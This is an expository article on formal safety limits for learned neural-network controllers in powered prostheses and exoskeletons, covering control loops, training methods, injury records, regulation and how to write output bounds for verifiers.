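# Formal safety limits for learned controllers in robots attached to people

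## Learned controllers in devices attached to a person

A powered prosthesis is an artificial limb with a motor in one or more of its joints. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears over their own limbs. Both need a controller, a program that reads sensors and computes what the motors should do many times a second. Engineers have usually written this program themselves and tuned it by hand for each user. In a growing number of research devices, a neural network computes the motor commands instead. A neural network is a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm sets from data.

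A formal safety limit for such a network is a mathematical condition on what the network may output, or on what the device may do as a result, together with a stated set of situations in which the condition must hold. For example, a limit might require the target ankle angle to stay between −14 and 24 degrees for all sensor readings. Training alone does not guarantee that a network will meet such a limit. A network can copy a healthy walk very closely and still, given a combination of readings absent from its training data, send an unsafe angle to a motor attached to someone's leg.

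### The ankle and its control loop

In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) trained a network to control a powered ankle prosthesis. Two motion sensors, one on the upper leg and one on the lower leg, each measure the angle of their part of the leg and how fast that angle is changing, 100 times a second. The network takes in a tenth of a second of movement at a time, which is ten readings of these four quantities, or forty input numbers. It uses several readings partly because the recent course of the movement matters and partly because single readings are noisy. Its single output is the target ankle angle.

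Control engineers call a function from readings to actions a policy. Here the policy is the network, and the target angle it sends on is the command. The command does not move the foot by itself. That is the work of a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a much older and simpler device, which compares the target angle $\theta^*$ with the measured angle $\theta$ and sets the motor's torque. In its textbook form the rule is

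$$\tau = K_p(\theta^* - \theta) - K_d\,\dot\theta .$$

The first term acts like a spring between the foot and its target. If the command is 10 degrees and the foot is at 4, the motor pushes towards 10, and pushes less as the gap closes. The second term resists speed, as a damper does, so that the foot does not swing past the target and back. An engineer chooses the constants $K_p$ and $K_d$. The ankle does not always reach the commanded angle, because a person leaning their weight on the foot can hold it several degrees away.

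The next sensor readings depend on what the motor has just done and how the wearer has reacted, so the policy, motor, device and person form a closed loop. The state is the set of physical quantities, such as joint angles and velocities, that describe the device and its user at one moment. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) write such a system as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where the function $f$, which the learning algorithm does not know, gives the next state from the present state $x_t$ and the command $u_t$. For a prosthesis, much of $f$ describes how the wearer moves and reacts.

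### The network and how it gets its weights

The ankle policy has three hidden layers of 32 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $R(z) = \max\{0, z\}$, so each hidden layer computes $x^{l} = R(W^{l}x^{l-1} + b^{l})$. With forty inputs and one output, the network has 3,457 weights and constants, which is very small by current standards.

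Two features of this design matter for safety limits. First, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Wherever the same units are switched on, the output is a linear function of the inputs, so a program can analyze the network exactly. Second, the last layer applies no ReLU or other function after its weighted sum, so the architecture allows any real number as output, including a command of 60 or 600 degrees.

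Majd and colleagues trained the network by imitation learning, using demonstrations. They recorded one healthy person walking without a prosthesis and calculated the true ankle angle from a third sensor on the foot. They then trained the network to reproduce that angle from the other two sensors. Simchowitz and colleagues call this simple form of imitation behaviour cloning, in which the algorithm fits the recorded data and has no further contact with the expert or the environment.

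Reinforcement learning needs no recorded commands to copy. The policy tries commands, normally in simulation, and a formula called the reward scores the result; training shifts the weights towards behaviour with a higher total score. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, trained a hip exoskeleton this way, against a simulated body with 26 muscles whose own controller was also learning. In the last stage of training, the main part of the reward at each time step was, for each hip,

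$$0.3\,\hat u\,\hat\omega - 0.15\,\hat u^2 - 2\max(0, |\hat u| - 0.8)^2 ,$$

where $\hat u$ is the torque command as a fraction of the maximum and $\hat\omega$ is the hip's speed, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The first term favours torque that helps the hip along, the second discourages large torques, and the third adds a penalty beyond 80 per cent of the maximum.

That penalty discourages torque above the threshold but does not prevent it, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh it. At full hip speed the expression is largest at about $\hat u = 0.81$, already over the threshold, and the trained policy's torque peaked at 0.83 in simulation. Here the overshoot is small and harmless. An earlier stage of the same training used a cruder reward, and the resulting policy applied maximum torque for most of each stride and reversed it abruptly around the time the foot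 left the ground, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a safety concern.

### Why designers want learned controllers

One argument for learned controllers is that people differ. Patrick Slade, who works on wearable robots at Harvard, says in an interview, Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026), that a fixed controller "might help one person and hinder another", and that differences in strength, balance and movement matter even more among patients. The person also changes in response to the device. When an exoskeleton starts to help, the wearer uses their muscles differently, so the right controller settings change as an engineer tunes them. Majd and colleagues give a similar reason for using learning in prosthetics: the combined dynamics of person and machine vary over time and are hard to model.

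Hand-built controllers need a lot of manual work to handle this variety. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three layers. A high-level controller classifies what the user is doing, such as climbing stairs; a mid-level controller computes the joint torques for that activity; and a low-level controller drives the motor. Tuning the mid-level controller can take trained clinicians up to five hours per user. The high-level controller can also misclassify the activity. People with a lower-limb amputation take 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, so a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time still picks the wrong activity 30 to 40 times a day, and each mistake can upset the user's balance.

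Their own system replaces the upper two layers with networks trained on about 59,000 recorded stance and swing phases from 18 people with above-knee amputations. The policy commands torques while the foot bears weight and positions while it is in the air, and it receives no label for the activity. Only four people tested the system on level ground, ramps and stairs: three able-bodied volunteers using an adapter and one person with an amputation. Peak ankle torque rose with walking speed in the training data and for two of the able-bodied volunteers. The third, the only participant new to the device, put weight on it in an unusual way that was outside the policy's training data, and torque fell as speed rose.

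The hip exoskeleton has stronger evidence. Yuan and colleagues tested a single policy on eight healthy adults without retraining it for each person. Walking with assistance took 19.7 per cent less metabolic energy than walking with the device unpowered, and 9.1 per cent less than walking without it, even though the device weighs nearly six kilograms. Park, Song and Kang (2026), in *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, also trained a hip policy entirely in simulation, without motion-capture demonstrations, and then ran it on hardware. Learned control of worn devices therefore works, at least in the laboratory and on short outdoor courses. However, a roadmap paper for exoskeleton controllers that work across activities, summarised in Georgia Tech's *Woodruff School Research Explores Future of AI-Powered Exoskeletons* in August 2026, lists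 safety among the remaining obstacles to wide use.

### Average error and the worst output

The usual measure of a trained network is its average error on data not used to train it. For a prosthesis, this average can mislead in two ways.

Offline tests of a learned controller use sensor data recorded while another controller was running the device. Shim and colleagues compared their policy with a conventional controller on the same leg. When they fed the policy recorded sensor data, its ankle angle differed from the conventional controller's by 0.97 degrees (root-mean-square). When the policy drove the leg itself, the difference was 3.14 degrees. Small deviations changed the next sensor readings, which led to further deviations, and the leg drifted into states that the training data covered poorly. They concluded that offline accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

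Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the drift can be far worse. In some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error in operation that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of time steps. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. The theorem concerns specially constructed hard cases, and they also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. The result does not show that an ankle will behave this way, but it rules out any general argument that a controller accurate on the recordings will be accurate on the leg.

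An average can also hide a single large error, even if the test data are perfect. At 100 commands a second, ten minutes of walking produces 60,000 commands. If one of them is wrong by 40 degrees, the user might well notice it on the stairs, but it raises the average error by less than a thousandth of a degree, which is too little to notice in a results table.

Networks do have such isolated errors. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve with one input variable. Its worst error was 0.19, nearly seventy times its average error of 0.0028. More data does not generally solve the problem. They prove that, for broad classes of ReLU networks, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error on every input grows exponentially with the number of input variables and with the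 depth, for any method that learns from samples alone. In one of their examples, with 15 input variables and seven layers, this number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Achieving a low average error takes only a moderate number of samples.

The theorem applies to someone who knows a function only from its values at sampled points. Someone building a prosthesis also has the trained policy's parameters, which a program can analyze directly. The builder's question is also easier, because checking that no command exceeds 24 degrees does not require knowing the right command for every input.

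### What makes a limit formal

A formal limit replaces a requirement too vague to prove or refute, such as "the ankle should move safely", with a condition that is either true or false of a given input and output. Majd and colleagues write the condition as a predicate $\Psi(y, x)$ on the network's output $y$ and input $x$. For the range they used in their walking tests, $\Psi$ is $-14 \le y \le 24$, in degrees. Other conditions restrict how quickly the command may change, or apply only in certain postures.

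The full claim is that, for a policy $\pi$ and a set of inputs $X_r$, the condition $\Psi(\pi(x), x)$ holds for every $x$ in $X_r$. The claim is incomplete without $X_r$, and leaving it out causes a lot of confusion about "guaranteed safe" networks. $X_r$ might be 150 recorded moments of walking or every combination of readings within stated ranges, and a claim about the second set is much stronger.

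The evidence needed depends on the set of inputs the limit covers. If the set is a list of recorded moments, it is enough to run the network on each one and check the output. A continuous range contains infinitely many inputs, so it requires a proof. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) treats the two cases separately. Its method for correcting a network guarantees the limit on the samples supplied. For the inputs in between, it uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property over a whole region. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property.

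A limit on the command is a safety property, a condition that must hold at every moment. A single command of 60 degrees violates it, no matter how many good commands the controller has issued. A performance goal such as saving energy is instead judged on an average. Yuan and colleagues report a 19.7 per cent energy saving, which they calculated by averaging each person's metabolic rate over the last two minutes of a six-minute walk and then averaging the savings across eight people. One clumsy step barely changes that figure, and no single step could show that the goal had failed.

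Yuan and colleagues' exoskeleton needed both kinds of requirement, and neither can replace the other. They trained the policy with a reward for the saving, and throughout the trials they used a separate software limit on torque and an emergency stop under an operator's supervision. When they left out one stage of the training, the policy settled on almost no torque, peaking at 14 per cent of the maximum, and for about a third of each stride that torque worked against the leg. This policy would meet any sensible torque limit, but nobody would want to wear an exoskeleton controlled by it.

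## Why limits matter when the user is attached, and where the numbers come from

People who work near an industrial robot can stay out of its reach. Someone wearing a powered ankle cannot, and the case for formal limits on learned controllers rests largely on that difference. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The wearer cannot get away from the device while it is moving.
2. The device acts directly on the wearer's joints and balance.
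3. The wearer's own movement will sooner or later give the policy readings unlike any in its training data.
4. A policy that learns by trial and error on a person makes its errors on that person's body.

If all four premises hold, a bad command can hurt someone before anybody has time to react, so the designer should rule it out in advance. Each premise faces a sensible objection, and some of these objections seriously weaken the argument.

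### Switching off, pushing back and hitting the stops

An emergency stop lets someone switch off a device that the user can't step away from, but it works well only against faults that persist. Yuan, Androwis and Zhou (2026), in *SMAT*, tested a hip exoskeleton on a treadmill with an operator supervising and an emergency stop available. Its policy was trained in stages, much like the hip policy described earlier. The exoskeleton receives 50 commands a second, so if the operator needs half a second to notice a fault and press the button, it receives 25 commands in that time. The ankle prosthesis, at 100 commands a second, would receive 50.

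Stopping can also be dangerous. In *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed the risks of exoskeletons and gave two examples of a malfunction, unintended movement and the device stopping. A person in mid-stride is relying on the leg to carry them, so the designer has to decide what the leg does when it loses power. An FDA clearance file (2025) describes two solutions. When the EksoNR, an exoskeleton for rehabilitation clinics, loses power, its knees lock and its hips swing free, much like an unpowered leg brace. The Atalante X balances itself without crutches, and clinics must use it with a separate safety system.

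An emergency stop also needs someone to press it, and a wearer who is alone has to notice the fault and reach the button while trying not to fall. Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024), in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, gave veterans an exoskeleton to use at home, where the FDA required a trained companion. Participants recorded 403 reasons for not using the device, and 177 of them were that no companion was available. Spungen and colleagues ask for safety features that would reduce or remove the need for one. The market is already moving that way. Kardoudi (September 2026) reported in *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet* that the FDA had authorised the sale of Eve, a self-balancing personal exoskeleton for walking hands-free indoors.

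Even a weak motor may hurt someone who can't resist it. At full power, the hip motors in the treadmill trials produce 25 newton-metres (Nm), about the turning effect of a 2.5-kilogram weight held a metre from the joint. A healthy adult can resist that, and the five participants, none of whom had a mobility impairment, moved their hips in much the same pattern with assistance as without. But medical exoskeletons are for people with paralysed or weakened limbs, who may be unable to resist the motor or even feel it pushing.

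*Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed injuries from robotic gait trainers and found none among the healthy participants. The comparison with patients is weak because there were only 14 healthy participants, and each used a robot on a single day. Still, it is plausible that patients are injured more easily, as Bessler and colleagues suggest, because they are more likely to have poor circulation, reduced sensation, uncontrolled muscle activity or low bone density.

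Fragile bones can break without a violent movement. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* describes a participant with fractures of both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened the participant. The cause is uncertain, but one possible cause is the force on the heel as it lands, which reaches only about 36 per cent of body weight in such exoskeletons.

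A prosthesis user has no muscle acting on the artificial ankle, so they can oppose the motor only by putting weight on the foot. While the foot is in the air, almost nothing opposes the motor, so even a weak one can turn the toes down far enough to catch on a step.

Mechanical end stops, the hard limits of a joint's travel, address part of this worry because they work whatever the software does. However, Majd and colleagues point out that either the wearer or the controller could drive the robotic ankle into its stops and damage it, so they wanted the policy to keep clear of them. The stops also allow the same range of angles at every moment, so they can't prevent the toes from pointing down as the foot swings over a kerb, where that position is wrong, because it is right for pushing off.

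### Unfamiliar movement, and learning on the body

Collecting enough training data to cover unfamiliar readings is hard, because putting on the device can itself change how a person walks. Majd and colleagues tested the ankle prosthesis policy on the same healthy person whose walk had supplied its training data, now wearing an ankle bypass, a carbon-fibre structure that lets someone with two sound legs walk on an artificial ankle. The device added weight and sat out of line with the leg, so the person's strides became slower and less symmetrical and fell outside the training data.

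Sensors add another mismatch. In simulation, the hip policy receives the hip joint's true angle, but on the real exoskeleton it receives the motor's angle. Straps slip and soft tissue compresses, so the motor's angle can exaggerate how far the hip has moved. The speed signal is also noisier.

A new walking speed, however, does not seem to be much of a hazard for the policy that Yuan, Androwis and Zhou trained. They trained it only at 1.25 metres per second, then fed it published recordings of ten other people walking at 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 metres per second. With a limit of 15 Nm, peak torque stayed between 11.6 and 12.3 Nm at all three speeds, and the timing remained stable. But the recordings were of steady walking, and the policy's torque could not affect the recorded movement. The researchers list slopes, disturbances and clinical patients among the conditions still to be tested, so the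 case that worries people, a stumbling patient, remains untested.

The premise about trial and error is the least relevant to present devices. The ankle policy copied recordings and the hip policy practised on a simulated body, so neither learned on a wearer. Training the hip policy on a real body would hardly have been possible, because the last stage took about 66 million simulation steps. If each step is one command, at 50 a second, that is about 15 days of nonstop walking.

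Even in simulation, Yuan, Androwis and Zhou capped the policy's torque at 6 Nm while it first learned when to push, so that its exploration would not disturb the simulated walker. They raised the cap to 25 Nm only for the final stage. A policy that kept learning after its user took the robot home would face the same problem with a real walker. For now, training in simulation mostly replaces the fourth worry with the third, because the simulated body never quite matches the real one.

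### Recorded injuries

A worn device could hurt someone in the ways described above, but the evidence on how often this happens is patchy.

The largest count comes from Bessler and colleagues' review of stationary gait trainers, which hold a patient in a harness and move the legs through a walking pattern, using either a motorised frame over a treadmill or moving plates under the feet. Across 50 studies and 985 participants, the review lists more than 169 device-related adverse events (unwanted occurrences during treatment). They affected between 79 and 124 people, or 8 to 13 per cent. More than half were injuries or discomfort to the skin and the tissue beneath it, and the studies mostly reported cuffs, straps and harnesses as the cause. Another 40 concerned muscles, bones and joints, and 21 were mainly changes in blood pressure.

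Bessler and colleagues rated three events as severe: an open skin wound, a tendon disorder and a broken shinbone. The patient with the fracture had an incomplete spinal cord injury and had completed 18 half-hour sessions with half of their body weight supported. At the start of the nineteenth session, they complained of pain at the front of the knee. The machine was apparently working as intended, and the clinicians reported no unusual event that could have caused it. A later scan found low bone density, though not low enough to have ruled out the training.

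In *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and Font-Llagunes (2021) screened 87 studies of exoskeletons that people walk around in. Only 36 gave any information on adverse effects. These included skin abrasions, fractures of the heel bone and of the talus (the ankle bone above it), and one severe hyperextension of the knee (bending backwards past straight). Only one study reported falls, in three patients.

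An earlier review, *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, appears to describe the same study. It attributes three falls by two participants to mechanical programming errors in the exoskeleton, and more than ten falls by a third participant to faulty crutches. An overhead tether caught every fall. The two reviews differ on who fell and why, which suggests how hard it is to reconstruct these events from the published record. In both accounts, errors in the device's programming made at least one person fall.

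Spungen and colleagues' trial is much better controlled. It randomly assigned 161 veterans with spinal cord injuries either to a wheelchair alone or to a wheelchair plus an exoskeleton that they could use at home for four months. After assignment, 12 of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group had at least one serious adverse event, compared with 14 of the 83 in the wheelchair group. Of the 11 fractures in the whole study, nine were unrelated to the exoskeleton and had causes such as wheelchair falls and transfers. The other two, both of the heel bone, were found when participants first stood and stepped in the device, without a fall. X-rays suggested that these two fractures might already have been there. After the investigators added foot X-rays to the screening, they saw no more fractures related to the device.

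This result is reassuring about the exoskeleton as the trial used it, but less so about heavier use by unscreened people. The investigators excluded 210 of the 424 volunteers they screened, 64 of them at least partly for low bone density, and the exoskeleton group wore the device for an average of only 86 minutes a week.

Powered devices can also involve fewer adverse events than unpowered ones. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* reports 17 adverse events over 100 training sessions with a powered exoskeleton and 31 over 100 with passive leg braces. Fit seems to matter a lot. *The ReWalk ReStore™ soft robotic exosuit* reports a trial of a soft, clothing-like device for people who have had a stroke. About 70 per cent of the way through, the manufacturer suspected that badly fitted parts were causing most of the problems and retrained the staff at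 every site. Device-related adverse events fell from 13.5 per cent of visits to 1.3 per cent. Staff and patients had also had more practice by then, so the retraining may not explain the whole drop.

Regulators collect reports after a device goes on sale. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for powered exoskeletons lists 17 reports for 2021 to 2025, 12 of them from the last two years. Codes for fractures appear nine times, although one report can carry more than one code. Seven reports list no problem with the device or its use. Nobody can turn these figures into a rate without the number of users or hours of walking.

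One entry does concern control. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025), Wandercraft began recalling three of its exoskeletons in the United States because they could lose their sideways balance and make the patient fall. The FDA gives the cause as use error. Until Wandercraft could supply new instructions, operators had to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session. Because the exoskeleton is designed to balance by itself, it is hard to separate operator error from a shortcoming of the controller.

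The rates in all these sources depend heavily on who was counting and how. Bessler and colleagues included only studies that made some statement about adverse events, but still judged the information incomplete in eight of the 50. Events per 100 participants ranged from 3 for one gait trainer to 259 for another. Most of the second figure comes from one small group's complaints about a harness, which other investigators might not have recorded. Attribution varies as well. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* reports 81 adverse events in 242 exoskeleton sessions, and the assessors attributed eight of them to the device.

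None of these counts covers powered prostheses, and there is no evidence that a neural network caused any of the injuries. Most participants were supervised, often after careful screening. The record is therefore strong evidence that worn devices act directly on the body, but it is little help in estimating how often a learned policy would send a dangerous command. A limit on commands might have prevented a fall caused by a programming error, or a knee being driven backwards, but it would do little to stop a badly fitted cuff from rubbing skin raw. Harm that occurs while every limit holds needs separate treatment.

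### Where the numbers come from

When Bessler and colleagues wrote in 2020, designers of worn devices had no table of the loads at which tissue starts to be injured, from which they could set a limit some way below. Researchers had concentrated on collisions, in which a robot strikes a person once. A cuff instead presses and drags on the skin for half an hour at a time, and the sideways drag, or shear, is hard to measure. Accurate load cells are bulky and expensive, and the thin sensors that many researchers use instead respond to humidity and the curve of the limb as well as to force. Without injury thresholds, designers take their numbers from several other sources.

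One source of these numbers is the hardware. Majd and colleagues chose the range of −14 to 24 degrees for their walking tests with the ankle's hard limits in mind. Their device has a spring-like mechanism in parallel with the motor, so either the motor or the person's weight can move the joint, and they wanted the angle to stay in range in both cases. Such a limit protects the machine first and the wearer indirectly. In simulation, the same researchers used an upper limit of 10 degrees, which has no medical meaning. They picked it because it was harder to satisfy and so a stricter test of their method.

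Another source is the range of motion of human joints, from which designers of exoskeletons choose the part that their device needs. They do not all choose alike. The clearance file for the Atalante X sets it beside the EksoNR:

| Movement, in degrees | Atalante X | EksoNR |
|---|---|---|
| Hip flexion | 90 | 135 |
| Hip extension | 5 | 20 |
| Knee flexion | 110 | 130 |
| Knee extension | −5 | 0 |
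| Ankle, foot upwards | 0 | 10 |
| Ankle, foot downwards | 9 | 10 |

Neither knee goes past straight, and the negative figure presumably means that the Atalante X stops five degrees short of it. This directly protects against hyperextension, provided the device's joint stays aligned with the wearer's. A slipped strap or a poor fit can misalign them. *Study on the Influence of Rotation Axis Misalignment* reports that shifting an exoskeleton's knee axis by one centimetre changed the torque on the wearer's own knee by at most 6 to 22 per cent, depending on the direction of the shift. A two-centimetre shift changed it by at most 18 to 55 per cent.

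Ranges like these also describe a typical body. Many people who need an exoskeleton have stiff joints or muscle spasms, and limited range of motion or spasticity contributed to 39 exclusions from Spungen and colleagues' trial. If someone's knee bends only 80 degrees, a device that permits 110 has no useful limit on flexion for that person.

Limits for one person have to come from someone who has examined that person. Majd and colleagues suggest that a patient's doctor or prosthetist could use the medical history to identify harmful postures, such as combinations of joint angles that raise the risk of osteoarthritis, which the policy should then avoid. Their illustrative example forbids ankle angles between 1 and 3 degrees whenever the thigh is between −2 and −0.5 degrees. Such limits are difficult to set because a clinician may well know that a posture is bad for a patient, but hardly anyone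 can say at exactly which angles the harm begins and ends.

Trials sometimes set numerical limits for the patient instead of the machine. Spungen and colleagues excluded anyone whose hip bone density was more than 3.5 standard deviations below that of a healthy young adult, or who had less than 0.60 grams of bone mineral per square centimetre at the knee. These thresholds are better founded than most limits on the machines because they draw on research into fracture risk, but they don't restrict what the device may do once someone is wearing it.

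Yuan, Androwis and Zhou chose the torque limits in their 2026 hip exoskeleton trials out of caution. The motors can produce 25 Nm, and the policy had trained with that full range, but the treadmill tests used limits of 10 and 15 Nm. The researchers call these limits conservative and give safety as the only reason for them. They do not derive either figure from the strength of the hip or the tolerance of the skin. This is a reasonable way to begin testing on people, but it does not establish where harm would start.

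In these trials, the policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each hip, and the onboard computer multiplies it by the chosen limit to get the torque. Lowering the limit from 15 to 10 Nm therefore shrinks the whole pattern of assistance by a third without changing its shape, whereas a limit that cut off only the peaks would distort it. Each participant walked for five minutes under each setting. The peak torque averaged 8.1 Nm with the lower limit and 12.2 Nm with the higher one, about 81 per cent of the limit in both cases.

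Because the policy's outputs are scaled to the limit, changing the limit after training also changes the system that the policy controls. The policy's inputs include its own last three outputs, as fractions of the maximum. An output of 0.8 meant 20 Nm in the last stage of training but means 8 Nm in a trial with the lower limit, so the same input now corresponds to a much gentler push. Nothing went wrong in the trials.

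A stricter limit also reduces how much the robot helps. The exoskeleton delivered an average of 13.6 watts of helpful mechanical power with the lower limit and 23.8 watts with the higher one, while power working against the leg stayed at about 0.1 watts in both cases. The stricter limit therefore cut assistance by more than 40 per cent with no measured gain in safety. Nothing in the data suggests that the higher limit, 15 Nm, was too much, but a test of five healthy people walking for five minutes was unlikely to reveal a problem.

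### What regulators and standards require

In the United States, the rule for powered exoskeletons grew out of the FDA's 2014 decision on a single device, the ReWalk. The FDA's 2015 order turned that decision into a general regulation and placed these devices in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The order lists measures against each risk. It lists a dozen for falls, including clinical testing, training and software checks. For bruises, abrasions and pressure sores, it lists only clinical testing, training and labelling, even though skin injuries make up a large share of those recorded.

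The regulation, 21 CFR 890.3480, sets no maximum torque, joint angle or speed in the January 2025 text on FindLaw. The manufacturer chooses the limits and has to show that they work. It must carry out "software verification, validation, and hazard analysis", test the device's commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions, and show that the safeguards are accurate. Clinical testing must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the manufacturer must train clinicians, users and companions.

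In medical software, "verification" means checking that a program meets its specification, usually through tests and reviews. The regulation does not require a mathematical proof that covers every input. The closest requirement is to test under worst-case conditions, but this depends on the tester being able to find the worst case. An engineer can often work it out from the design of a conventional controller, but for a neural network with forty inputs, the worst combination of readings may be one that nobody would think to try.

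The Atalante X clearance shows how the rule works in practice. Under this procedure, Wandercraft had to show that its exoskeleton was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, not that 110 degrees is a safe amount of knee flexion. The joint ranges therefore appear as one line of a comparison, alongside walking speed and battery life. Wandercraft reported that the exoskeleton had passed its electrical, mechanical and software tests, and its clinical studies recorded no serious adverse events. The FDA's letter also refers the company to guidance on when a software change requires a new submission. A manufacturer that retrained a network after clearance would have to decide each time whether the change required one.

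IEC 80601-2-78 is the international standard for medical robots that physically interact with patients. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2024) has republished it with its first amendment. The standard covers the basic safety and essential performance of robots that help people with an impairment to move, whether for rehabilitation, assessment or daily support. It includes medical exoskeletons but not personal care robots, which have their own standard, ISO 13482.

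It also excludes artificial limbs and refers their makers to another standard, ISO 22523. In American law, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) likewise lists external limb prosthetic components in a different section from powered exoskeletons, and the exoskeleton rule applies only to devices worn over an existing limb. A company that used the same network in a hip exoskeleton and a powered prosthetic ankle would therefore have to meet two sets of requirements, and the exoskeleton rule's requirements for software verification and hazard analysis would apply only to the exoskeleton.

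## Writing a limit as a condition on the network's output

A joint range can be one line of a table in a clearance file. Before a program can check a network against that range, someone has to write the range as an inequality and specify which quantities the inequality compares, in what units and at what times.

The claim to check is that the predicate $\Psi(\pi(x), x)$ holds for every $x$ in the input set $X_r$, where $x$ is the forty sensor readings and $\pi(x)$ is the command $y$. Majd and colleagues use this form. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), an earlier paper from the same research group, used it for networks unrelated to prostheses.

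The input set needs finite bounds, even for a limit meant to hold "for all sensor readings". If one reading grows without end while the others stay fixed, the output of a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line, and unless that line is level, the command leaves the range of −14 to 24 degrees. Real sensors have a finite range, so a designer can choose a lowest and a highest value for each of the forty inputs, which makes $X_r$ a forty-dimensional box. The box also contains readings that no leg could produce, such as a thigh angle that jumps between its extremes a hundred times a second. These may be the only readings on which a limit fails. The designer can exclude many of them by adding inequalities on the inputs, such as a cap on the difference between neighbouring thigh readings.

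Verifiers usually check a limit by searching for a violation of it. Most accept queries written in VNN-LIB, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the de facto standard. A query lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier searches for values that meet them all. To check the ankle's range, the designer asks for an $x$ in $X_r$ with $\pi(x) < -14$ or $\pi(x) > 24$. Any such $x$ is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none exists, the limit holds throughout $X_r$.

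### Three limits for the ankle

The simplest limit is a global bound, a fixed lowest and highest command:

$$-14 \le y \le 24 .$$

A command can stay inside this range and still swing from one end to the other between two steps. Majd and colleagues point out that a network can change its output faster than the prosthesis can move or the wearer can adjust, and that noisy sensors make the command jitter. They therefore also used a rate bound,

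$$|y(t) - y(t-1)| \le \Delta ,$$

where $y(t)$ is the command at step $t$. They tested $\Delta = 1.5$ and $\Delta = 2$.

A conditional constraint applies only in certain situations. In the illustrative posture limit described earlier, the ankle must avoid a narrow band of angles while the thigh is in a certain position. If $\varphi$ is the thigh angle, the limit is

$$\text{if } -2 \le \varphi \le -0.5, \text{ then } y \le 1 \text{ or } y \ge 3 .$$

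The violation degree measures how badly a command breaks a limit. It is the distance from the command to the nearest permitted value, and it is zero if the command is permitted. The table gives the violation degree, in degrees, of two commands under each limit, with $\Delta = 2$ and the thigh at −1 degree.

| Command | Previous command | Global bound | Rate bound | Conditional constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
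| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 31 | 20 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

After a command of 5 degrees, the rate bound allows 3 to 7, so a command of 2 is one degree too low. It is also inside the forbidden band, one degree from either edge. The command of 31 is far from the forbidden band but also far outside the ankle's range.

Two of the published definitions of violation degree contain errors. For the rate bound, Majd and colleagues give it as $|\Delta\alpha - \Delta\alpha^{\max}|$, the distance between the change and the largest permitted change. This works for an upward jump, but for the drop from 5 to 2 it gives $|-3 - 2| = 5$ instead of 1. The correct expression is $\max(0, |\Delta\alpha| - \Delta\alpha^{\max})$. For the conditional constraint, they describe the violation as the distance to the forbidden box if the angle is outside the box, and zero otherwise. Taken literally, this gives a forbidden command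 of 2 a score of zero and a harmless command of 12 a score of 9. Code that followed the printed definitions would therefore produce wrong numbers. The errors are probably slips in the writing, since the accompanying results make sense only with the intended definitions.

Even with the right definition, violation degrees are hard to compare across limits. The forbidden band is two degrees wide, so no command can violate the conditional constraint by more than one degree. A low average violation under this limit is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, and the frequency of violations is more informative.

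The distance runs along the ankle angle only, because the policy can't move the thigh. With the thigh at −0.6 degrees and an ankle command of 2, the shortest way out of the forbidden box would be to move the thigh by a tenth of a degree, but the violation degree is 1 because only a change in the ankle command counts.

### Why a rate bound needs the previous command

A policy that receives only sensor readings has no record of its last command. Given the same forty readings, it sends the same command, say 4 degrees, whether the previous one was 3 or 15. With $\Delta = 2$, 4 degrees is acceptable after 3 but not after 15. No predicate $\Psi(y, x)$ can express this limit, because $x$ and $y$ do not determine whether it holds.

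Majd and colleagues solved this by adding the last ten commands to the network's inputs, for a total of fifty. The previous command, $y(t-1)$, is then part of $x$, and the rate bound becomes two linear inequalities, $y - y(t-1) \le \Delta$ and $y(t-1) - y \le \Delta$.

A designer who didn't want the extra inputs could compare two runs of the same network instead. Successive windows of ten readings share nine of them, so eleven readings, or 44 numbers, determine both commands. The designer can then require the two outputs to differ by at most $\Delta$ for every possible set of eleven readings. This condition is precise, but it involves two outputs, so it does not fit the form $\Psi(\pi(x), x)$. It was also awkward to check because, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the query language assumed a single network with one input and one output, so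 users had to merge several copies into one model file before verification. The new version lets a query refer to several applications of the same network.

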